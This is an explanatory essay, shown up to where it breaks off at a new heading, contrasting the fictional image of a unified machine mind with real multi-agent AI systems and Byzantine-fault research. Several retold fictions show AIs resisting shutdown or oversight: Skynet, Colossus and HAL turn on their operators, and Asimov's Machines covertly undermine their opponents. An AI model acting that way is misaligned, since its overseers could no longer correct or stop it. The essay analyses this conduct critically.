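# The fear of a single machine mind, from Skynet to real groups of AI agents

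## What the picture of a single machine mind claims

Films, novels and news reports often show artificial intelligence (AI) as a single machine mind with one goal that controls many networked computers or robots. The best-known example is Skynet, the military computer system of the *Terminator* films. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a robot from the future explains how Skynet will start a nuclear war. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and takes over all strategic decisions from people. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on August 29. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires its missiles at Russia, because the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home.

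Groups of AI agents at work in 2026 look more like an office than a single mind. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Suppose a company wants to move its old billing program into a newer programming language. One agent reads the code, splits the job into forty pieces and writes a short brief for each. Other agents take the pieces, rewrite them, run the tests and record in a shared file that one part works and another fails because the dates are in the wrong order. Two agents repair the same fault in incompatible ways, and a third has to choose between the repairs. Everything the agents pass to one another is text, and a patient engineer could read all of it.

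People use the name Skynet for many different things. Kellman and Bahr (2026) report in *James Cameron tried to warn us* that "Skynet Day" has become shorthand for an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. They also quote a Reddit user who wrote "Skynet is Here" after learning of Lavender, a program that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military uses it to draw up lists of possible targets. There may be strong objections to Lavender, but it is a scoring program that doesn't control robots, and the military says human analysts examine the targets independently. In 2016 Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. That worry applies even to a single weapon that doesn't communicate with other machines.

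### Six claims in one picture

The picture of a single machine mind combines at least six claims. Each can be true while others are false, and the later sections test real systems against this list.

1. One goal: all the machines work towards the same end.
2. One shared memory: whatever one machine sees or learns, all of them know.
3. Central command: orders come from one place, and the machines do not choose their own tasks.
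4. Parts that always obey: no machine refuses an order, misreads it or wanders off into a task of its own.
5. A sudden awakening: at some moment the system becomes self-aware, and from then on it behaves differently.
6. Hostility to humanity: the system treats people as enemies and sets out to kill or subdue them.

The *Terminator* stories themselves show that some of these claims can hold without the others. The robot that describes Skynet in the second film is one of Skynet's own models, which the human resistance has reprogrammed to protect people, so the same hardware can serve the opposite goal. The killer robot of the first film, alone in 1984, has no shared memory to consult. It knows little more about its target than a name and a city, and it shoots two other women called Sarah Connor first. By the third film, Skynet has no central core and runs as software on thousands of servers.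 In a scene that the director, James Cameron, cut from the second film, Skynet locks its robots' ability to learn so that they will not think too much, a precaution it would not need if they obeyed automatically.

Central command and obedience are easy to confuse. An army has central command, but soldiers still desert. A flock of starlings turns together without any bird giving orders. The difference matters in practice for AI agents because one agent may assign all the tasks in a group and still have no guarantee that the others will carry them out as intended.

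The awakening is the vaguest claim on the list. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) use the Skynet scene as a case study for students in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*. They ask what this "self-awareness" is, why it frightened Skynet's creators into trying to turn it off, and whether some other ability would have frightened them sooner or later anyway. The word could mean at least three things. It could mean conscious experience, for which no agreed test exists. It could mean that the system has accurate information about itself, for instance that it is a program and that its operators can stop it. Or it could mean a jump in ability. Only the second meaning is necessary for the plot. To resist a shutdown, a system has to detect that one is coming and have some goal that the shutdown would frustrate, and it could do both without conscious experience. The film's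 awakening is also less abrupt than its famous timestamp suggests, since Skynet has been learning for 25 days by then.

Skynet's hostility can be read in more than one way. In *Terminator 2* it attacks after people try to shut it down, which makes the attack look like self-defence. In the first film's harsher version, Skynet regards all humans as a threat and decides in a microsecond to exterminate them. Burton and colleagues used the milder version to ask their students whether it was reasonable for a critical part of a national defence system to fight back against perceived threats to its existence. A designer who gave such a system the job of surviving an enemy attack might have built in the dangerous behaviour without any hatred. A third possibility, which films show less often, is that a system harms people because nothing in its goal takes account of them.

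Some researchers have offered much of the picture as a serious forecast. The Goethe-Institut's *Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick opened his 1997 book *March of the Machines* by predicting that an AI network and superior robots would subjugate humanity by the middle of the 21st century. Such a forecast could come true without any awakening, or come only partly true, with powerful machines controlled by several rival owners. Calling the whole forecast right or wrong would therefore leave out most of what people would want to know.

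### What an AI agent is

The agents in the office scene run on language models. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word, or part of a word, is to follow. Software picks one of the likely options, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Repeating this process produces an essay, a computer program or a message to another agent.

Developers train the program to produce those probabilities instead of writing the rules by hand. They start with a huge collection of more or less random numbers, called weights, and have the program predict the next piece in an enormous quantity of existing text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the correct answers more likely. In later rounds, the developers adjust the weights again to favour answers that follow instructions and attempts that complete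 a task. Then they normally freeze the weights, and every copy of the finished model contains the same ones.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own record of what it has read and done. Its context is the text it can currently see: its instructions, the documents it has opened, the messages it has received and the results of its actions. The context serves as working memory and has a limited length, so on a long job older material has to be dropped or summarized.

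A line of notation shows how these parts fit together. At each step the model computes

P(next piece of text | context, weights)

that is, the probability of each possible next piece, given the context and the weights. Two instances of one model have identical weights and, as a rule, different contexts. When an instance reads a document, its context changes and the weights stay as they were. No other instance learns what the document contained unless some text travels from one to the other. Even two instances with the same context can diverge, because the software usually picks the next piece partly at random.

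A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a request to run some code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's context, and the model writes its next command based on that result. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment, whether or not they share a goal. Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to others.

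Three instances of one model might write a report on flooding in a small town. The first, the orchestrator, assigns fifty years of rainfall records to the second and the minutes of the town council to the third, and each sends back a page of findings. If the second instance finds that the rain gauge was broken for two years but leaves this out of its page, the orchestrator will write confidently about two years for which no measurements exist, even though that fact is in the second instance's context.

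The six claims describe this trio poorly. It has one goal, to the extent that the orchestrator's briefs convey it. Central command is weak, since the orchestrator assigns the work but sees only what the others report. Obedience is likely but not certain, as the third instance may misread its brief and summarise the wrong decade. The trio has no shared memory, and the work requires neither an awakening nor hostility. The three instances have different information to work from, but they share the same weights, and therefore the same habits and blind spots. If the model tends to confuse inches with centimetres, all three may make that mistake and fail to catch it.

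### One controller, a team or a market

Seen from outside, very different arrangements can look like one mind with many bodies.

Some systems do have a single controller. In some warehouses, for example, a central program steers every cart. The carts have sensors and motors but make no plans, and if the program stops, they all stop. It is fair to call this many bodies under one direction, and central command and obedience both hold, apart from breakdowns. Skynet controls its army of armed robots in the same way, at least in the simplest version of the story.

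A team is many agents with one goal, like the three instances and their flood report. Each member decides what to do from what it knows. Members have to tell each other things, and they can duplicate work, contradict each other or wait for a message that never comes. If one drops out, the others may well carry on. Sharing a goal does not make them one mind, just as it does not make the players of a football team one mind.

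The last arrangement is closer to a market, with many agents that have different goals and affect one another. Burton and colleagues offer the "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015 as a real counterpart to Skynet. In these crashes, high-speed trading programs reacted to unusual conditions on the stock market and set off a feedback loop. When prices fall, some programs sell, which pushes prices lower and causes more selling. The programs belonged to competing firms and had no common plan, and nobody intended a crash. None of the six claims describes what happened, but billions of dollars were lost. Burton and colleagues point out that such programs have little or no understanding of the difference between losing dollars and losing lives.

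The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. If there is one controller, people can look for it and switch it off. If there is a team, they may have to stop every member, or at least cut the channel the members use to exchange messages. A market has no leader to find, so the useful remedies are rules for the interaction itself, such as the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. The arrangements can also be combined, as when one company's team of agents negotiates with another's and one of those agents steers a fleet of carts.

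### The label "Robot Deus"

"Robot Deus" is another name for the imagined machine ruler. No well-known book, film or theory seems to have introduced the name. *Deus* is Latin for "god", and the name resembles several better-known ones.

The oldest phrase is *deus ex machina*, "god from the machine". In ancient Greek theatre, the machine was a crane that lowered actors playing gods onto the stage. The phrase now describes any sudden, improbable rescue of a plot, and writers on AI like to pun on it. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina*, for example, is an essay about the self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski, who in 2015 filed the founding papers of a nonprofit called Way of the Future.

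The closest match is Deus Ex Machina, a character in *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) who speaks for the machine city and whose face is a swarm of small flying robots. The audience sees many bodies with one face and one voice, which is roughly what "Robot Deus" suggests.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari's book about the future of humanity is called *Homo Deus*, which The American Scholar's *More Than Human* translates as "Man God". Replacing the man with a robot gives the label. But in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On Homo Deus*, Harari denies that a robot revolt will exterminate humanity. He expects people to upgrade themselves step by step, merging with robots and computers.

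Religious language is common in this area. Hipple, in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, applies it to the AIs of science fiction. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" who present a "God-like" superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities, as inevitable. "Robot Deus" is best treated as a loose label for a godlike collective of robots. The word "godlike" also implies power, which is not part of the six claims. How unified a system is does not determine how much it can do, since a single machine mind could be feeble and a disorganised crowd of capable agents could do great damage.

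## Networked machine minds in fiction, 1909 to 2003

The earliest well-known story of a world that depends on a single networked machine contains hardly any of the six claims, and almost sixty years passed before one story contained them all. *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a future in which people live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room, and press buttons for food, music, medicine and conversation. The Machine supplies everything. Vashti, the main character, gives lectures over it, knows several thousand people through it, and kisses its instruction book when she is troubled.

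The Machine never speaks, and the narrator attributes no wishes to it. Committees of people publish the instruction book, handle complaints and punish offenders, but they do not really control the Machine. Its designers died long ago, each of their successors has learned only a portion of the directions they left, and by the end nobody understands the whole. The Central Committee announces big changes, such as the return of religion, but in the narrator's view it no more causes them than kings caused wars.

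In the most frightening scene, Vashti's son Kuno climbs an old ventilation shaft to the surface and breaks a seal on the way. Long white worms, part of the "Mending Apparatus", close the leak and come up after him. They wind around his legs and drag him below, and one of them pierces the throat of a woman who has come to help him. The worms also carry down brushwood, bundles of fern and everything else that will move, which looks more like clearing up than hunting, though Kuno is sure that something evil is at work. He tells his mother that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them, but it can't, and the Machine and the people fail together.

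In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the collapse starts with gasping noises in the music and bath water that stinks. People complain and then get used to it. When the beds stop arriving all over the world on the same day, a crowd decides that somebody is meddling with the Machine to make himself king. The real cause is that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and complaints about the committee in charge of it have to go through that committee. People treat the Machine as one being, and even as a god, but the worshippers supply most of that unity themselves. One believer prays mainly to the screens, another to the lifts and another to the Mending Apparatus, and each asks the favourite part to intercede with the whole.

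Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* added a deliberate war on humanity, which Forster had left out. It also introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are artificial people of flesh and bone, which a factory on a remote island sells by the million as workers and soldiers. Each robot has its own brain, with no link to the others.

The robots therefore have to organise as human rebels would. Those in the French port of Le Havre set up an organisation and issue a manifesto, and robots elsewhere seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. The order to kill all mankind and then go back to work reaches the island as bales of printed leaflets on the mail boat. A blast on the factory whistle starts the attack. The robots are commanded like a political movement, with a leader named Radius and later a Central Committee.

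The human characters cannot agree on why the revolt happened. Dr. Gall, the factory's physiologist, confesses that he secretly changed the robots' "irritability" because Helena, the director's wife, hoped that robots that were more human would understand people better. Busman, who keeps the accounts, objects that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one in a million. He blames the number of robots, and the customers who kept ordering more. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone who profited. Čapek does not settle the argument, but the robot Radius sounds much like a human conqueror. He wants to be master over people, and when Alquist later asks why the robots destroyed humanity, Radius tells him to read history.

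To stop it happening again, the director, Domin, wants a factory in every country, each making "National Robots" with their own colour and language, so that robots from different factories will hate one another and humanity will be safe. He assumes that the robots can unite because they are all alike, and that a manufacturer can prevent this by design. The plan is repellent, and it comes too late, because the leaflets arrive minutes afterwards. Characters in such stories rarely think, as Domin does here, about how the machines are organised instead of how strong they are.

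The robots still have separate minds after their victory. They keep digging coal and running nine million spindles, although there is no room left for what they have made and nobody to use it. Helena has burned the formula for making robots, so they are dying out. Radius orders Alquist to dissect live robots to recover the formula, but when Alquist picks Radius, Radius asks why it should be him. Another robot, Primus, threatens to kill Alquist to protect the robot woman he loves.

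### Computers that join up

Electronic computers gave writers a different way to put many machines under one will, by wiring them together. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant Machines each manage the economy of one region of the Earth. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that their apparent small mistakes are deliberate and quietly reduce the influence of the Machines' opponents, because the Machines judge that humanity will be better off if they stay in charge. People have lost control of their future without a war, a machine awakening or any ill will, and Calvin is content with that.

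*Answer* (Brown, 1954) tells a far more dramatic version in about 250 words. Engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one super-calculator and ask it whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." When a man leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

In this story, the connected machines wake suddenly with one goal, a shared memory and a central command. The story is a joke, and Brown doesn't explain why connecting a great many calculators would give them a will that none had before, or how a calculator could throw lightning. Later fiction repeatedly makes two of the same assumptions, that enough connected machines add up to a mind and that this mind will immediately stop anyone who tries to turn it off. The only violence in Brown's story is the killing of the man at the switch, and Brown doesn't say what the new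 god intends for the trillions watching.

In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone network becomes a mind by accident. After satellites link the telephone exchanges, every telephone rings one night. A group of engineers guess that the network now has more switches than a brain has nerve cells and that they have heard it being born. Markoff's *The Coming Superbrain* (2009) traces the idea of spontaneous self-awareness in a computer network at least as far back as this story and connects it with Skynet. In his summary, quoted in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, the network acts like a newborn baby and causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Both sources date the story to 1961, but *Playboy* first printed it in January 1965.

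Clarke's network does enormous harm because it is exploring, like a baby that breaks things. It has no plan and no hostility towards anyone. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, read the story as a teenager. According to Time, he remembered it as being about the point at which enough connected computers start to "breathe, think, react autonomously". He did not think the Web would come alive in that way, but he expected it to affect society in ways that nobody could predict from its parts.

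Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) starts from the same premise but has the opposite mood. The computer that runs a lunar colony becomes conscious after its owners keep adding hardware to it. It is lonely, likes jokes, befriends a repairman, and helps the colonists win their independence. So writers of the 1960s did not assume that a conscious machine would automatically be hostile.

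D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), put linked machines in charge of nuclear defence. In the film, the United States gives control of its missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain, because a machine cannot panic or act out of anger. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. The two machines start by exchanging simple arithmetic, move quickly through known mathematics, and then communicate in a language that no human can follow.

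The two governments are alarmed and cut the line. Each machine then fires a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the connection in time to save an American air base but too late to save a Soviet oil complex. Later, technicians try to secretly disable the missiles during routine maintenance, and Colossus sets off two of them in their silos. Finally, the machines speak as one combined system and tell the world that it will rule in order to prevent war, as its makers instructed.

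Colossus follows its assigned goal further than its makers wanted and treats interference as an obstacle to that goal, but it does not hate anyone. It has missiles, cameras and people instead of an army of robots, and it makes the people do its building work by threatening to kill others. The two computers obey their common purpose completely while the people keep plotting. The computers' merger is plausible within the story because the rivals already want the same thing, since both governments built a machine to prevent an attack.

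Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) added hatred of humanity to the fictional machine mind. China, Russia and the United States have each built a vast underground computer to run a war too complicated for people. One of the computers wakes up, links itself with the others and feeds them the data for killing until only five people are left. The combined machine, AM, keeps those five alive for 109 years to torture them. It hates people because they gave it a mind and nothing to do with it except war. It can think, but it cannot travel, rest or enjoy anything. AM has one goal, one memory, absolute control of its tunnels and machinery, a moment of awakening and a limitless hatred of humanity, so all six claims apply to it.

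In the fiction of those years, computers of the same make sometimes disagree. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, predicts that a part of the antenna will fail. Mission control checks the prediction with an identical computer on Earth, which finds that HAL is mistaken. This gives the crew their first solid evidence that something is wrong with HAL. HAL blames human error, and after the crew discuss disconnecting it, it starts killing them.

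### Real defence computers and their false alarms

By the time Jones and Ellison were writing, the United States already had a continental network of military computers called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). The Air Force opened the first centre in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent readings over telephone lines to about two dozen windowless concrete buildings. In each, a computer with tens of thousands of vacuum tubes combined the readings into tracks, which operators watched on screens. An operator pointed a light gun at a suspicious track and assigned a fighter or a missile to it. The computer calculated an interception course and could send it directly to the aircraft's autopilot.

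SAGE was closer to the idea of a single machine mind than most machines of its day. It pooled data from many sensors, served a single purpose and could steer distant weapons. But it was only semi-automatic, since operators had to identify the aircraft and choose the weapon. Each centre covered its own sector and passed tracks to its neighbours, and a second computer stood by in case the first broke down, as it often did. SAGE also had no authority over the nuclear missiles and bombers that would have struck the Soviet Union, whereas Jones's plot depends on his machine having that authority.

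The best-known computer scares of the Cold War came from simple faults. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. Screens there and in other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

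On June 3, 1980, the warning screens again showed missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed from one command post to another. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command posts test messages that should have reported zero missiles, but a failing 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

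These alarms weigh against the idea that the danger lies in machines acting as one. The computers had no goals that conflicted with their operators' goals. They passed on a mistake efficiently, and people averted disaster by comparing sources that did not share it. If every screen and sensor had drawn on one memory, as in the picture of a single machine mind, the officers would have had nothing to check against, and the system would have been more dangerous even without any hostility.

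The film *WarGames* (1983) is much closer to the 1979 alarm than to *Colossus*. A teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer has one goal and considerable power, but it can't tell a game from a war. It fills NORAD's screens with imaginary Soviet missiles and, still playing, tries to find the codes that would launch real American ones. The teenager has it play noughts and crosses against itself. It learns that some games have no winner, runs through every nuclear strategy it knows with the same result, and stops.

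### Skynet and the machines it sends out

Skynet never appears in *The Terminator* (1984). Everything the audience knows about it comes from Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029 who was born after the nuclear war and has spent his life fighting the machines. He describes defence network computers, in the plural, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", and adds, "They say it got smart." He is repeating what others told him about how Skynet became intelligent and turned hostile.

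Reese has seen an industrial war first-hand. Machines rounded people up into camps for orderly disposal and kept some, including Reese, alive to load the bodies. Large "Hunter-Killer" machines patrol the ruins, and robots in human skin infiltrate the shelters. Skynet commands all these machines, but the plot of the series begins with its defeat by people who could organise without a single machine mind. The resistance has already smashed Skynet's defence grid when it sends a robot back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, the mother of the resistance's future leader.

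The robot, a Terminator, then has to act alone, because Skynet does not yet exist in 1984 and cannot receive reports or send new orders. The Terminator looks up its target in a telephone book, repairs its own arm and eye, and imitates her mother's voice on the telephone to learn where she is hiding. When a caretaker knocks on the door, it chooses a reply from a list on its internal display. Its relentlessness comes from its fixed goal, and the story would work much the same way if Skynet had been a human general.

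Later prints of *The Terminator* acknowledge the works of Harlan Ellison, who had complained that the film borrowed from "Soldier", his television episode about a fighter from the future. His complaint did not concern AM. Skynet is also a simpler character than AM. It wants to win a war and takes no pleasure in anyone's suffering.

*Terminator 2* (1991) gives Skynet a history. Cyberdyne, a computer company, has kept the broken chip and the arm of the robot from the first film. Its engineer Miles Dyson develops a revolutionary processor from them without knowing where they came from. The military puts Cyberdyne computers into its stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and with a perfect record, and Congress funds Skynet because of that success. Much as in Forster's story, people hand over control step by step because the machines work so well. Skynet's awakening matters so much only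 because they have already given it control of the missiles.

When the characters tell Dyson what his work will lead to, he helps them destroy it. They have a chance to stop Skynet because, at this stage, it still depends on one laboratory, a few relics from the future and a group of people who can change their minds.

Skynet's robots are less dependable than its reputation suggests. In Terminator 2, the resistance has captured a Terminator and reprogrammed it to obey John Connor, Sarah's ten-year-old son, who tests it by ordering it to stand on one foot. After John forbids it to kill, it shoots a guard in the legs and says that he will live. It obeys Skynet's enemies until the end, when it decides that its own chip must be destroyed as well. John orders it to stay, and it refuses. It cannot destroy itself, so it asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel.

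A scene in the longer cut of *Terminator 2* bears on whether Skynet trusts its own machines. ScreenCrush's *The Most Important Scene in Terminator History Is a Deleted One* recounts how John asks the reprogrammed Terminator whether it can learn. It can, but only after someone opens its head, takes out the chip and switches it from read-only to a setting that lets it store new lessons. Sarah and John do this with the Terminator's guidance. Sarah then wants to smash the chip, but John talks her out of it.

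In this scene, the robot explains that Skynet sets the switch to read-only when it sends units out alone. Sarah guesses that Skynet doesn't want them to think too much, and the robot agrees. The restriction is therefore Skynet's choice, not an ordinary feature of the chip. The most natural reading is that a robot far from Skynet's control might learn other loyalties, as this one does.

Cameron cut the scene from the cinema version, which limits how much can be read into it. He said the reason was time, because the film ran to about two hours and forty minutes and he wanted two hours and twenty. For cinemas, he dubbed in a line saying, in effect, that the robot learns more the more contact it has with humans. ScreenCrush argues that the cut turned the robots from machines that need a person to unlock them into machines that grow by themselves. Cinema audiences in 1991 therefore saw Terminators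 that could learn freely, while Skynet's worry about their obedience appears only in the Special Edition.

*Terminator 3* (2003) returns to the problem of obedience. Here, Skynet's best weapon against a disobedient machine is another machine that can take it over by force. A newer robot seizes control of an older one's body and orders it to kill John. The older robot's hands reach for him, but it still has its earlier mission to protect him, and it smashes its fists into a car and shuts itself down.

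### The Borg before and after the queen

For their first seven years, the Borg of *Star Trek* were the purest hive in popular science fiction. They are living people, fitted with machine parts and connected so closely that they share one goal and one memory and no longer act as individuals. In their first appearance, the episode "Q Who" (1989), the starship's counsellor Deanna Troi senses all their minds together and no leader among them. Their ship has no bridge or central control room, and if an enemy destroys a large part of it, the rest keeps working and starts repairs.

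In Star Trek, the Borg's shared link makes them strong because every member receives an order at once, but it also makes them vulnerable to orders from outsiders. In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the Borg capture the starship's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, and turn him into their spokesman. The android Data uses Picard's connection to send an order through the link, and every drone on the ship goes to sleep. In "I, Borg" (1992), the crew rescue a single drone, which gradually acquires a name, a friend and opinions, and then return it to the hive. When the Borg next appear, its sense of being an individual has spread to the others on its ship, who no longer know what to do.

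The film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996) gave the Borg a queen with a face and a body. She bargains with Data, tries to seduce him and loses her temper. Her character solved a problem for the screenwriters, since a hero can't have much of a conversation with thousands of identical voices. The queen claims to be the Borg as a whole and dismisses questions about whether she rules them. But drones act on her orders, and the drones around her die when Picard kills her.

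That ending would have made no sense in 1989, when the Borg were defined by having no leader to kill. The queen makes the hive more like Skynet, and easier to defeat. Writers tend to add a central ruler even when they started with something stranger, because drama works better with a ruler who can explain her plans and then lose. This is a good reason to be careful about assuming that a coordinated group must have a leader.

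### The quarrelling programs of The Matrix

In *The Matrix* (1999), Morpheus, the leader of a group of human rebels, tells the newcomer Neo that people created AI, "a singular consciousness that spawned an entire race of machines". The machines won a war against humanity and now keep people unconscious in pods, drawing energy from their bodies and feeding their minds a simulated world. Morpheus doesn't know which side struck first, but he knows that people darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power.

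The film soon undermines the idea of a singular consciousness. The machines police the simulation with Agents, programs in dark suits and earpieces that can take over the body of anyone still connected. During an interrogation, their leader, Agent Smith, sends his colleagues out of the room, takes out his earpiece and confesses to Morpheus that he hates the simulation and wants to leave it. The other Agents come back and ask what he was doing. Although the Agents look like parts of one mind, Smith can keep a secret from the others by removing his earpiece, so the machines do not all share one memory.

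In *The Matrix Reloaded* and *The Matrix Revolutions* (both 2003), the programs in the machine world have conflicting aims. The Architect designed the simulation and wants to keep it balanced, while the Oracle, a program that studies human choices, wants to unsettle it and helps the human rebels. Obsolete programs are supposed to return to the machines' central computer for deletion, but some go into hiding. The Merovingian, an old program, runs a smuggling business among these exiles and keeps one of them, the Keymaker, prisoner. Neo also meets two programs, a couple, who have bargained with the Merovingian to smuggle out their daughter because the machines would delete her for having no assigned purpose.

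Agent Smith, in the Matrix films, is the most extreme case. Neo seems to destroy him at the end of the first film, and Smith is then supposed to return for deletion. He disobeys and discovers that he can turn other people and programs into copies of himself. By the end of the trilogy, almost everybody in the simulation is Smith. The copies finish one another's sentences and pursue a single goal without dispute. When one of them absorbs the Oracle, it gains her foresight.

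Smith is thus the nearest thing to a single machine mind in the trilogy, and the other machines can neither control nor remove him. Neo travels to the machine city and offers to fight Smith in exchange for peace. Deus Ex Machina, the face that small flying machines form to speak with him, roars that the machines need nothing, then asks what he wants. The deal works because Smith turns Neo into another copy of himself while Neo's body is still connected to the machines. They send a surge through that connection that destroys every Smith at once, so the perfect copying that gave Smith all his power also makes him vulnerable to a single attack.

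The single-mind reading has some support. While Neo fights, thousands of armed machines that have broken into the human city of Zion stop at the same instant and wait, then leave together when the fight is over. Somebody can evidently give an order that they all obey, and the face speaks as if for all the machines. But this doesn't prove that they share one mind, since a head of government can also speak for a country and call a ceasefire. The films do not show whether the little machines that make up the face think for themselves, or whether the face is more than a temporary mouthpiece.

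The machines' hostility is also more complicated than Morpheus's briefing suggests. *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of animated films that accompanied the sequels, presents the war's history as a file from the archive of Zion, the human city. Even in this human record, the war grows out of a long political conflict in which people did much of the provoking. After a robot kills its owner to avoid being scrapped, people begin destroying robots in large numbers. The survivors found their own nation, trade successfully and apply to join the United Nations. Human governments reject the application and later bomb them. At the end of the trilogy, the Architect promises to release the people who want to leave the simulation, and he is offended by the suggestion that he might break his word.

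The machine side in *The Matrix* resembles a state, with a security service, a black market, refugees and one program that copies itself out of control. In the opening section's terms, it is a multi-agent system with a strong central authority that controls some members and bargains with others. Its reputation as a single mind comes largely from the first film's briefing and the Agents' identical suits.

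### The works against the six claims

Of the works in the table, only Ellison's story meets all six claims, and it has no robot army. Skynet comes close in the war Reese describes, but much less so in the scenes the films show. Some entries are judgement calls, particularly those for Clarke's network, because nobody in the story can know its aims.

| Work | One goal | Shared memory | Central command | Parts that always obey | Sudden awakening | Hostility to humanity |
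|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* (1909) | No will of its own | No | Weak, by human committees | Until they break down | No | No |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | During the revolt | No | Yes, as in a political movement | No | No | Yes |
| *Answer* (1954) | Implied | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes | Only towards the man at the switch |
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1965) | Unclear | Implied | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No, harm through exploration |
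| *Colossus* (1966, film 1970) | Yes | After the two computers link | Yes | The machines do, people do not | Partly | No, rule by threat |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* (1984, 1991) | Yes, for Skynet | Not with robots sent to the past | Yes, during the war | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Borg without a queen (1989) | Yes | Yes | No | While connected | No | They take what they want |
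| The Borg with a queen (1996) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, as conquest |
| *The Matrix* trilogy (1999 to 2003) | No | No | Partly | No | Not shown | Mixed, and open to a treaty |

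## Why many machines do not easily act as one: distributed computing and robot swarms since 1980

Engineers found it harder to make real machines act as one than the stories suggest, where machines usually become one as soon as somebody connects them. During NORAD's false alarm of June 1980, command posts on the same network showed different numbers of missiles.

Machines must agree on what has happened and what to do next before they can have a shared memory, a central command or parts that always obey. From 1980 onwards, computer scientists proved exact limits on such agreement. An imaginary fleet of cargo robots illustrates these limits. Five computers control it, three in Madrid and two in Wellington, New Zealand, almost exactly on the other side of the Earth. Each computer has a copy of the fleet's orders, and a cable joins the two cities.

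### Agreement when some machines send false messages

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three computers cannot always survive the failure of one. Engineers had assumed that the two good computers would outvote the bad one, but they can do so only if they are working from the same information, and the bad one may send each of them different information.

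Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) turned the result into a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Several generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution must guarantee that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the commander's order.

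With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible. Suppose that Anna, a loyal lieutenant, receives the order to attack. Boris, the other lieutenant, tells her that his order was to retreat. Either Boris is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Anna receives the same messages in both cases. If Boris is lying, the commander is loyal and Anna must attack. She cannot tell the cases apart, so she must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Boris who receives the order to retreat must retreat, whatever Anna tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore split them by ordering one to attack and the other to retreat.

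Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order on to the other two and then follows the majority of the three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

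In general, it takes at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

The number of messages the original method needs grows quickly. Four generals need 9 messages to agree on one order, seven (enough to tolerate two traitors) need 156, and ten need 3,609. Later methods need far fewer. Unforgeable signatures also help, because a commander who signs two contradictory orders leaves proof. Lamport and colleagues showed that with signed messages, loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are. When computers vote on a result, the good ones must still outnumber the faulty ones, which is why Pease and colleagues put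 the minimum with signatures at 2f + 1 computers, where f is the number of faulty ones.

This research had a military purpose not far from Skynet's. The US Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command helped pay for it, and the 1982 paper discusses a missile defence system with several computing sites. A faulty radar may send different readings to different sites. Connecting all the sites to the same wire does not solve this, since one computer may read a weak signal as a 0 and another as a 1.

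The robot fleet's five computers could tolerate one that sends false messages, but tolerating two would require seven computers. Even one is too many if all messages between Madrid and Wellington pass through it, because it can change them, which is as bad as cutting the cable.

### A dead machine looks like a slow one

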